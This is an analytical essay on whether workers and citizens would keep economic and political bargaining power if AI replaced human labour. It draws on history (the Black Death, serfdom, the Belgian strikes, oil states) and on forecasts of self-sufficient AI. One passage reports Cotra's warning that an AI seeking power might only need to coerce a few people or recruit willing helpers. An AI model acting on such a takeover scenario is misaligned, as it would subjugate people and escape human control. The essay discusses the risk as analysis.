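By late 2026 the price threshold was still far off. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with workers receiving 66% of national income, and nothing like the collapse of that share in their AGI scenarios had happened. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen 2026), a July talk at the AI company Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen said he expected no mass unemployment, because he thinks many jobs will still require humans and institutions will change slowly. He says the United States took 40 years to make good use of electricity, and he expects AI to spread faster than that but still take more than a year or two. His forecast is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but he accepts that AI is already very powerful.

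Cost is another reason for delay. Thompson and his co-authors cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also warn that computing may not keep getting cheaper as it has. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although the specialised chips used for AI kept improving for longer.

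The output threshold looks just as distant outside AI research. Cotra observes that in every major sector, removing all the people would still stop all output. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but if nobody could do farm work, its tractors would stand idle and people would starve. She proposes three milestones for any sector. At "adequacy", machines can just about make progress alone. At "parity", removing the people does less harm than removing the AI, and at "supremacy", removing the people increases output.

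AI research is probably the sector closest to adequacy. In 2026, Cotra thought AI had not yet reached it there, and that progress would stop within weeks if teams of AI agents replaced all the researchers. She was not certain of this, and expected AI to reach adequacy in the next couple of years. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy perhaps one more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, about twice the author's earlier estimate.

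These are forecasts by people who study AI risk. Adequacy would be hard to measure directly, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely manage it. A company's figures for how much of its code AI writes would not be enough to show that it had reached adequacy either, because AI could write nearly all the code in a laboratory where work would still stop without people to choose the experiments and notice when something had gone wrong.

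It is also unclear how well progress on software will carry over to other work. A writer at Redwood Research expects especially strong results on programming tasks that are easy to check, but work in many other jobs is harder to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between such clean tasks and messy ones among the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AI manage a real café and a shop, including the staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how quickly it can take over.

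AI can still fail at small office tasks. When a researcher at Epoch AI asked an AI to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, it made a mess of the footnotes. He gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do the whole job by the end of 2026, though very slowly, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028. He did not expect to lose his job as soon as AI could do the tasks he tested.

### AI that could keep itself running

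To need no people at all, AI would have to reach the self-sufficiency threshold. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

An economy without people would shut down unless robots maintained the power grid and the data centres. To grow, it would also need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations, as Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence. Even if AI were capable of running all this, if people were still doing the repairs when they died, the power might fail before the AI could build the robots it needed.

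Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen. They debate the difference in Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but agrees that they are not very useful yet. She thinks the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up fragile objects without crushing them, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that needs factory repairs every week because its motors wear out will not replace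 many workers.

Lee also expects even good robots to spread slowly. Six years earlier he had visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks that once someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap and reliable ones.

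Chip factories pose a different problem, because much of the knowledge needed to run them is not in any textbook. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the manuals. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart production, since thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because automating it would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her argument is stronger for chip factories than for their many smaller suppliers, which would be less profitable to automate.

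Chips are also the last step in a plan for industry on the moon that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises in his newsletter. Its machines would expand their own production over six generations, starting with gases, simple metals and solar cells, and would make all their own electronics only in the sixth. The planners think this could take just a few decades, but the machines would depend on chips from Earth until the end.

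A small group that controlled AI would not need an economy that ran entirely without people. Lee thinks AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, so the workers would need no special skills. He believes such a society would still need tens of millions of them, because someone has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine there breaks down. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might eventually be enough. She warns that an AI trying to take power might then need to coerce only a small number of people, or find enough willing helpers. Those people would be needed but might have little bargaining power, because such a small group is easier to guard and replace.

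Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running still takes tens of millions of people, and Lee does not disagree. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, work out how few people it could employ without harming the AI, and track that number as it shrinks.

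## Workers: scarcity, strikes and the vote

The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population within two years. The fields and ploughs were still there, so the surviving workers became much harder to replace. Wages rose, as the bargaining argument would predict. A building craftsman in southern England earned about 3 pence a day in the 1340s, 5 pence in the 1360s and 6 pence by the 1410s, while a labourer's pay rose from roughly 2 pence to 4. Food stayed expensive for a generation, which used up much of the early increase. But grain prices fell in the last quarter of the fourteenth century, and by the mid-fifteenth century a day's pay bought about twice as much as before the plague.

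Landowners used the law to resist higher wages. An ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 required people to work for what they had earned before the plague, and judges fined thousands who asked for more. The law could not hold wages down for long, because a landowner short of harvesters did better by quietly paying slightly more than his neighbours. Like the dockers, employers found it hard to act together. Serfs, who owed their lord unpaid work and were not allowed to leave without his permission, could also find other lords willing to take them in. Over the next century most English lords replaced unpaid labour with money rents.

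As England's population recovered in the sixteenth century, workers stopped being scarce, and by the early seventeenth century their real wages had fallen by about half from their peak. But they kept the legal freedom from serfdom that scarcity had helped them win. This is some reason to think rights can outlast the bargaining power behind them, although English landowners never stopped needing workers altogether.

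### Scarce workers who lost their freedom

Workers were scarce in eastern Europe too, but there the lords responded with force, in what historians call the second serfdom. A Polish law of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village. Another in 1520 required at least one day of unpaid work a week, which many lords later raised to several. In 1649 a Russian law code bound peasants permanently to their lords' estates.

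In 1976 the American historian Robert Brenner criticised colleagues who explained the end of serfdom mainly by population. He argued that labour scarcity alone could not have freed peasants in western Europe and bound them in the east. He thought the outcome depended on how well peasants could resist. Western villages had long managed their fields in common and opposed their lords together, while many eastern villages had begun as settlements planned by lords. In what became known as the Brenner debate, some critics replied that eastern villages were better organised than he supposed. Others emphasised Baltic grain exports, which made forced labour profitable, or the weakness of eastern towns, where runaways might otherwise have found work.

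A shortage of workers gives lords a reason to pay more, but also a reason to use force. Suppose a peasant needs 3 units to live on and his work is worth 5 to any lord. If lords compete for him, his pay approaches 5. A lord who can stop him from leaving can pay him only 3, saving up to 2. If a plague then raises the value of his work to 10, the lord can save up to 7 by keeping him there. Scarcity therefore helps the peasant only if he can leave.

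Landowners who relied on cheap labour kept opposing workers' freedom long after serfdom. Albertus's *Landowners and democracy* reports that scholars widely agree large landowners are often the group least likely to support democracy. One reason is that a secret ballot would make it harder for them to influence their workers' votes. The description of a dataset, *Replication Data for: Lord, Peasant... and Tractor?*, adds that machines could reduce landowners' opposition to democracy, because those who needed fewer farm workers had less need to control them politically.

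So needing workers sometimes made the powerful more oppressive, and replacing workers with machines made them less so. We can't safely assume that AI would have the same effect. A labourer replaced by a tractor could look for a job in a city, where other employers needed him. If AI could do nearly all work, a displaced worker would have no other employers to turn to.

### Why a frightened elite would share the vote

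Higher wages did not give workers a say in government. In most of nineteenth-century Europe only men with property could vote, and they had a reason to keep it that way. In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites offer workers the vote rather than money because workers can threaten revolt only occasionally, for example during a slump or after a lost war, and a promise of money is worth little once the danger has passed. Suppose workers earn 10 a year, can threaten revolt one year in five, and would get 13 a year from a revolution after its costs. If the elite offers them 16 a year, they will refuse, because they expect to get it only in the years when they are dangerous, for an average of 11.2. But if they had the vote, they could tax the elite every year and raise their income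 to, say, 14. They accept the vote because it does not depend on the elite keeping its word.

Oddly, this means that workers who are always a threat to the elite may not get the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them and they can therefore believe its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this helped to explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

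The elite can also use force. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, work out when it would prefer to extend the vote:

cost of repression > yearly loss from democracy ÷ (1 − β)

β is how much the elite values a unit of income next year compared with one now. If democracy would cost the elite 3 units a year and β is 0.9, the total loss is worth 30 units today. The elite will therefore extend the vote if crushing the revolt would cost 40, but not if it would cost 20.

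This condition does not include workers' labour, and people whom no employer needed could still revolt. But repression may do more harm to a government that needs its workers, since if it shoots or imprisons miners, it also loses the coal they would have produced. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that unrest frightened European elites because it both endangered them physically and disrupted industry. He thinks AI could reduce both dangers, by replacing workers and by making dissent easier to suppress. He cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped to quell it.

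Most people in today's democracies already have the vote, so whether it is permanent, as the theory assumes, matters more to them than how their ancestors won it. Aidt and Jensen list reversals, including in France under Napoleon III and in Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain and Portugal between the world wars. A vote protects people against a broken promise only while those in power cannot easily abolish it.

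### Testing the threat of revolution

Because researchers cannot directly observe how frightened an elite was, Aidt and Jensen used revolutions abroad as a proxy, assuming that a king who heard of an uprising in a neighbouring capital would worry more about his own. In 1848, for example, the Danish king followed the revolutions spreading across central Europe, and in March he made concessions to the crowd outside his palace. Lord Grey said "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow" when he introduced parliamentary reform in Britain after the French revolution of 1830.

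They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 major ones for their main tests. They left out coups and civil wars and did not count a country's own revolutions as threats to it. In some tests they gave more weight to events in nearby countries or those with a related language. They compared these events with changes in voting rights in 12 western European countries, allowing for income, education, urbanisation, population and war.

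One additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. Because extensions of the vote tended to last, Aidt and Jensen estimate a long-run effect of around 30 points. An additional revolution was also associated with 75% higher odds that a country would introduce a major reform that year. Nearby revolutions had larger effects than distant ones, and the effect was weaker in more unequal countries, where elites had more to lose from democracy.

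Some unmeasured cause might have produced both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen calculate that selection on unmeasured factors would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as strong as selection on measured ones to account for the whole result. They also found smaller effects in a sample of 21 European countries, including several in the east. They suggest this is because eastern governments more often used repression, which Aidt and Jensen could not measure there.

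The economist Roger Congleton, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), objects to the theory that elites extended the vote to prevent revolts. He points out that governments nearly always extended it through existing constitutional procedures, that no country had a large revolt before every reform, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. But if elites were acting to prevent a revolt, we would expect an orderly vote in parliament. The failed demonstrations are a better objection, because they suggest that a crowd was not enough by itself. Aidt, Leon and colleagues find support for the theory in African transitions and in Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 (*The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*).

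This evidence concerns fear of revolution more than strikes. Aidt and Jensen report that an earlier study found a link between strikes and voting reform in 12 western European countries, but that the link disappears after allowing for lasting differences between countries or for changes that affected all of them. The statistical evidence that workers won the vote by withholding their labour is therefore weaker than the evidence that they won it by frightening their rulers.

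### Belgium's general strike

Belgium came closest to a direct trade of labour for votes. In the early 1890s only about 137,000 men could vote in a population of around six million. Belgium was one of the most industrialised countries in the world, and its mines, ironworks and textile mills employed hundreds of thousands of people who had no vote. When parliament rejected a proposal to give all adult men the vote in April 1893, the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike.

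Around 200,000 people stopped work. Riots broke out in several towns, and troops and civic guards killed some strikers. Within about a week parliament accepted a compromise that gave every man over 25 at least one vote, and the party ended the strike. The electorate grew tenfold, to about 1.37 million. But the compromise also gave one or two extra votes to men who owned property, had enough education or were taxpaying heads of families. In the next year's election the governing Catholic party won a large majority.

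In 1902 the Workers' Party called another general strike, this time for an equal vote. More people joined than in 1893, but the government refused to give way, soldiers again killed strikers, and the party called the strike off. Belgian industry needed its workers at least as much in 1902 as in 1893, so their value to employers cannot explain why the 1893 strike succeeded and this one failed. A third strike, in 1913, won only a commission to study the question. Belgian men did not vote on equal terms until 1919. Aidt and Jensen note that this was one of several reforms that followed the Russian Revolution.

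The 1893 strike stopped production and raised fears of an uprising, and it is hard to say which persuaded parliament. If parliament was responding to the lost production, AI that could run the mines would have left the strikers with nothing to bargain with. If it feared an uprising, 200,000 angry people without work might have been just as persuasive, as long as the government still depended on soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

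### Which protesters bring about democracy

Peasants in poor countries grew the food that everyone ate, but the revolts they dominated rarely led to democratic reform, which suggests that being needed is not enough to give a group political power. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig report this finding in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), a summary for general readers of their paper *Who Revolts?* (2019). For the paper, they collected data on which social groups dominated mass opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006.

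Movements dominated by industrial workers did better than any other kind, and better than no mass movement at all. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study, also checked whether the result could arise because opposition campaigns tend to start where democracy is already more likely, and still found the link with industrial workers particularly robust.

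Dahlum and her co-authors attribute the workers' success partly to their desire for democracy and partly to their unions, parties and international networks, which helped them act together. A few thousand railway workers in one city can meet and stop the trains the same day. Peasants scattered across hundreds of villages cannot easily coordinate this way, and if they stop farming they are among the first to go hungry. The study doesn't separate the effect of the workers' organisation from that of the value of their labour, so it doesn't show how well a highly organised movement of people without jobs would do.

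Older evidence may also be a poor guide to how well protests work now. In *Only a Moment in Time*, Dahl et al. (2026) note that claims of a recent decline in the effectiveness of mass movements rest largely on descriptive patterns that do not adequately account for other causes. They retest these claims with a newer dataset of 1,452 movements since 1789, described in *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025).

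### Elites who wanted reform anyway

Some elites may have extended the vote without fearing anyone. In 2004 the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that many rich voters stood to gain from a larger electorate. When only 100 men can vote, a party can win by giving jobs and contracts to 51 of them at everyone else's expense, and any of the 100 might be among the losers next time. A party facing 10,000 voters doesn't have enough jobs and contracts to win a majority this way, so it has to offer things that benefit nearly everyone, such as the sewers and clean water that British towns badly needed in the nineteenth century.

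This reason for sharing the vote could survive the end of human work. A rich family that could catch cholera from the neighbours would want good sewers whether or not the neighbours had jobs. But this reason would matter less if the rich no longer shared a city with everyone else. Carvalho imagines wealthy families using robots to produce their own food, clothing and buildings, and elites keeping medical research and other public goods for themselves.

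Others think rising merchants and manufacturers demanded political rights to protect their property from the state. If that drove reform, the comparable group in an AI economy would be the owners of AI. They would have good reason to limit a ruler's power over them, but no particular reason to extend that protection to people who owned nothing.

Moral conviction is the most reassuring explanation for the extension of the vote, because a government that believed everyone had a right to vote would not withdraw it just because wages had fallen. Aidt and Jensen tested a version of this explanation by counting the writers and politicians in each country who supported liberal ideas, such as John Stuart Mill and Victor Hugo. Countries with more of them did not clearly extend the vote faster, and accounting for this difference did not weaken the effect of revolutions abroad. The count is a crude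 measure, because one widely read book may change more minds than fifty obscure authors. The result suggests that liberal ideas did not produce the reforms by themselves, but they may still have led a frightened elite to choose reform over repression.

Carvalho doubts that conviction would last, because he thinks shared work and a shared national identity help to create it, and AI would let the rich live apart from everyone else. But concessions have sometimes long outlasted the fear that produced them. Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Reforming to Survive*, trace the expansion of social policy to the threat of Bolshevik revolution. States that faced greater threats expanded it more, and some of the differences persisted for decades.

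### Whether democracy needs useful citizens

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that liberal democracy is an aberration that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Drago and Laine make much the same argument about industrial economies, and Duvenaud adds that educated, free citizens also made armies stronger.

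Liberal democracy spread along with industry and mass armies, which fits the claim. But Aidt and Jensen found that education and urbanisation mostly did not predict extensions of the vote, and that income predicted them only in tests of when reforms happened. War was a better predictor. It was associated with an increase of 3 to 4 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, although it did not clearly affect the timing of reforms. Two cases also count against the claim. The Soviet Union educated its people and depended on their work without letting them choose their rulers. India gave all adults the vote when fewer than one person in five could read.

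Duvenaud could answer that he is explaining which systems win in the long run, not why each reform happened. Democracy might have arisen for many reasons and then spread because democratic countries were richer and stronger. This version of his argument is harder to test but matters most for AI, because it implies that competition between states would stop favouring democracy once freedom no longer made a country more productive.

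Duvenaud expects the pressure to come partly from the unemployed themselves. Governments can tolerate protest today because most people have jobs and cannot block roads all day. If 30 or 40% of people were free all day, he thinks a state that allowed them the same freedom to protest would collapse, so it would take that freedom away. The state would also no longer need to let people move about freely to get to work. Wiblin points out a tension, since people would be losing political power just when they were more able than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud agrees that the trouble would provoke the crackdown.

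But a government facing that much unrest could also pay people to stay calm. If AI made the economy many times larger, a comfortable income for everyone might cost those in control a small part of their wealth. In Aidt and Jensen's condition, that would reduce the yearly loss from democracy and make concessions more attractive. A crackdown would then be the better choice only if AI also made repression cheap, which it may well do.

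Duvenaud also worries that citizens would turn against one another. When people create their own wealth, one person's success need not make anyone else poorer. If everyone lived on state payments from a fixed total, each group would gain by persuading the government that others deserved less, and might come to see other groups' free speech as a threat. He concedes that this depends on the total being fixed, and that people could instead campaign together for larger payments for all.

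### Automation and workers' political power

In *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu applies his own theory of democracy to AI. He argues that automation could weaken democracy by making employers and politicians less dependent on workers' cooperation, and so less worried about the damage discontented workers could do in factories and offices. He presents this as a risk to understand early, and says there is no conclusive evidence that the harms he describes are close or large. He also thinks governments could avoid them by steering research towards AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.

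His argument does not require AI to replace everyone, because even machines that kept a warehouse half running would weaken a strike. Carvalho reports that Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness. Carvalho himself considers a much worse case, which he calls a tail risk (an unlikely but extreme outcome), in which an elite that no longer needed workers might dismantle the public services that earlier generations had won.

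Workers' power in rich countries was falling long before AI could do much of their work. *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"* (Ahlquist and Ntounias, 2024) argues that unions have lost so much power that they can now do little to prevent democratic decline. It finds no correlation across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between the strength of unions and antidemocratic parties' share of the vote. The paper measures union strength by membership and by how many workers union agreements cover. Union membership may no longer reflect how much damage workers could do, or voters may turn against democracy for reasons unrelated to work. In either case, people in these countries have kept the vote through decades of union decline, though their employers needed them throughout.

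## Taxpayers: states that live on oil and states that live on their citizens

Governments depend on people's work because they tax it, even when they employ few people themselves. In the OECD countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions together bring in about half of all tax revenue. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and pensions, so taxes on work account for somewhat less than half. In the United States, income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025).

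If AI took over most work, the revenue from taxing it would fall along with the labour share. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, which proposes a tax on the use of AI, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing work:

maximum revenue from taxing work (as a share of the economy) = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

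Here ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax goes up. If ε is 1, the government can raise at most 37.5% of the economy's output from workers when they receive 60% of national income, and at most 9% when they receive 10%.

### Why a government that taxes people has to deal with them

To tax people, a government has to count them, record who owns which land, and employ officials who can keep accounts. Taxpayers can hide their income, move away or refuse to pay. Forcing each of them to pay is expensive, so rulers have often found it cheaper to offer something in return.

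Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, living on old fees and legally doubtful taxes. In 1640 he needed money to fight the Scots and had to call Parliament again. Within months its members made him agree that Parliament would meet at least every three years. They were mostly landowners, lawyers and merchants, whose money the king needed. Farm labourers, who had little to tax, gained no vote.

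A government that taxes wages gains when people earn more. Suppose a year of school costs the government 8,000 and raises a worker's pay by 3,000 a year for 40 years. With a 30% tax on wages, the government gets back 900 a year, or 36,000 in total. Without the tax, it gets nothing back, even though the worker's pay rises by the same amount.

Taxation does not guarantee any of this. French kings taxed their peasants heavily for more than 170 years without once calling the national assembly. But a ruler who lives on taxes has at least some reason to bargain with taxpayers and to want them to prosper.

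### What changes when the money comes from oil

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, and other scholars developed the idea in the 1980s. A government with large oil revenues can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to ask how it spends the money. It can give them jobs, contracts and cheap fuel in return for loyalty, and pay for more police and soldiers to deal with anyone still dissatisfied. It needs schools only for the engineers and officials who keep the oil flowing, and it may prefer not to educate people who could organise against it.

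Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, such as those that live on oil, to show what happens when a state depends less on its citizens. They argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the government uses its wealth to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. If AI produced most of the tax revenue, they think states would lose one of the main drivers of democracy.

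Drago and Laine compare AI to oil because both require a great deal of capital, and a few companies and states are likely to control both. They also argue that demand for human workers in some jobs would not protect people. Most parents might still want a human teacher, for example, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the school.

### Whether oil keeps authoritarian governments in power

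In 2001 the American political scientist Michael Ross published a comparison of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The more a country's economy relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even outside the Middle East. But countries differ in many ways besides oil, and bad government may itself cause reliance on oil, because a corrupt and unstable country may fail to develop any other industry.

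Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, more resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in only eight. It went with more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo also found no sign that resources harmed democracy when they used statistical models that covered 163 countries and allowed for lasting differences between them.

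In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies controlled most oil production in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One study they cite estimates that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil helps rulers by giving them money, it should have had little effect before these changes.

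The raw figures fit this explanation. Andersen and Ross count a country as an oil producer if its oil and gas are worth more than $100 per person a year, and as a major producer above $500. They compare how likely a country was to become a democracy in any one year:

| Period | Other countries | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1981–2002, major producers only | 3.51% | 0.74% |

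At the 1981–2002 rates, an authoritarian country without oil would have had about a 56% chance of becoming a democracy at some point in those 22 years, compared with about 29% for one with oil.

Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo interpreted their 53 countries. Many oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic. If patients on a drug recover a little while similar patients not on it recover fully, the drug probably isn't helping.

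But the effect is not large. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984, or perhaps 4.5% among the authoritarian ones. They say they cannot prove that the nationalisations caused the change. Several eastern European countries with little oil became democracies when Soviet power collapsed, which would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to oil. The models allow for the spread of democracy within a region, but that may not fully solve the problem.

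*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) says that hundreds of studies have examined the resource curse since 2001. Ross's earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and, in certain conditions, is associated with violent conflict in poorer countries. Ross helped to start this debate, so he is not a neutral judge, but the evidence that oil prolongs authoritarian rule seems stronger than the evidence against it.

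None of this shows that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil on countries that are already democratic. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is good news for today's democracies if AI income works the same way.

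### Norway, Botswana and the Congo

Norway found oil in 1969 and now has a state investment fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. Geologists found diamonds there the next year, and its economy was then among the fastest-growing in the world for decades. It has held regular elections throughout, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost and handed over power peacefully. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals that Drago and Laine value at over $24 trillion, yet the World Bank estimates that 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

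The usual explanation is that Norway and Botswana had good institutions before they had the money. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, and the economist Steinar Holden, who advised its finance ministry, doubts that countries in a very different position could easily copy its approach. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson credit Botswana's institutions to Tswana traditions that required chiefs to hear criticism at public meetings. The Congo, by contrast, had a brutal colonial government, then a dictator who ruled for 32 years, and then two wars.

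Institutions probably did matter, but these countries also differ in other ways that could explain the result. Botswana has about 2.5 million people to share its diamonds, while the Congo has over 100 million, and many of its minerals are still in the ground, earning no money. Botswana's diamonds come mostly from a few large mines that need heavy machinery. In much of the Congo, people can dig up diamonds, gold and coltan by hand, so an armed group can make money from a hillside soon after capturing it. Norway was already fairly rich when it found oil. Writers also tend to choose these countries because they are extreme cases, which makes the pattern look clearer than it is.

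Another weakness of these comparisons as evidence about AI is that people live very differently in countries whose governments rely on natural resources to a similar degree. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, and the Congo gets about a third from mining. Botswana gets roughly the same from diamonds in a normal year. Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Congo, but we could not tell from that sign which kind of country we were becoming.

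It also means Norway still needs its taxpayers. Most Norwegian adults work, and much of the remaining 70% of revenue comes from taxing what they earn and spend. Norway is evidence that a democracy can manage a large amount of oil money well, but not that a democracy would survive if its citizens contributed almost nothing.

### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are a better test because they rely less on their citizens' work. The Saudi state gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and migrants do nearly all the construction, cleaning and domestic work. Most working citizens of Qatar and Kuwait have government jobs, often with high pay and short hours. Gulf citizens generally pay no personal income tax and receive free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and help with housing.

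People whose work a state hardly needs can live well. In Oman, the number of children who died young fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, compared with a Middle Eastern average of 32. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Oman.

The migrants are in the opposite position. If all of them left Qatar, building sites, hotels and hospitals would close within days. But under the kafala sponsorship system, migrants' right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer, who could stop them from changing jobs. In 2020 Qatar let migrants change jobs without their employer's permission and introduced a minimum wage, but they still cannot form unions. In August 2022, three months before the football World Cup, migrant workers in Doha blocked a road because their employer had not paid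 them. The government said it would pay the wages, but it arrested some of the protesters and deported some of them.

Like dockers who bargain separately, each migrant is easy to replace, and the state can expel anyone who tries to organise the others. Gulf rulers learned early that workers they could not expel were more dangerous. In 1953 most Saudi employees of the oil company Aramco went on strike, and after more unrest the king banned strikes in 1956.

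Citizens live far better than migrants but have little formal power over their rulers. The Saudi king appoints all the members of his advisory assembly. Qatar held its first national election for part of its advisory council in 2021 and abolished such elections three years later. Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. His government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, including many women who had gained it by marriage. Losing citizenship also meant losing the right to its benefits, so even generous benefits can be insecure when the people who receive them cannot defend them.

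*Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between different subsidies and kinds of state spending, and found that their priorities were clear and consistent. But they cannot vote out a government that cuts what they value most. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, without giving its people an elected parliament in return.

### Why rulers pay people whose work they don't need

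Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and long-serving autocrats had ruled both. Yet child deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, while the president's circle kept most of the money. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) makes this comparison and argues that the outcome depends on whether rulers have faced a serious threat of being overthrown.

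Oman's rulers spent the 1960s and early 1970s fighting a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar. Sultan Qaboos, who deposed his father in 1970, continued the war but also rapidly expanded schools, clinics and roads. Eibl and Hertog think he used welfare to win over people who might otherwise have joined the rebels. Equatorial Guinea's rulers faced less of a threat, so they had less reason to share their oil money. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea had little to export until the 1990s. But Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea across many countries, and they report that subversion led oil states to provide more welfare. One of their tests compared threatened states with a weighted combination of similar states that had faced no such threat.

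The Gulf monarchies acted similarly during the Arab uprisings of 2011. The Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits, including 60,000 new security jobs, and his government banned demonstrations. Bahrain's rulers had less oil money and faced much larger protests, which they crushed with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict but that sharing a small part can trigger it.

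If Eibl and Hertog are right, Gulf rulers need their citizens' obedience, though not their work, and citizens can make trouble if they are neglected. Fear of unrest may not fully explain the rulers' generosity, since they also share a religion and often tribal ties with their citizens, and being generous is cheap where citizens are few.

Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people once AI could do people's work. A ruler who pays people out of fear can stop when the danger passes, as could the elites who promised workers money. They also expect AI to detect most plots early and drones to defeat armed uprisings.

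### How income from AI would differ from oil

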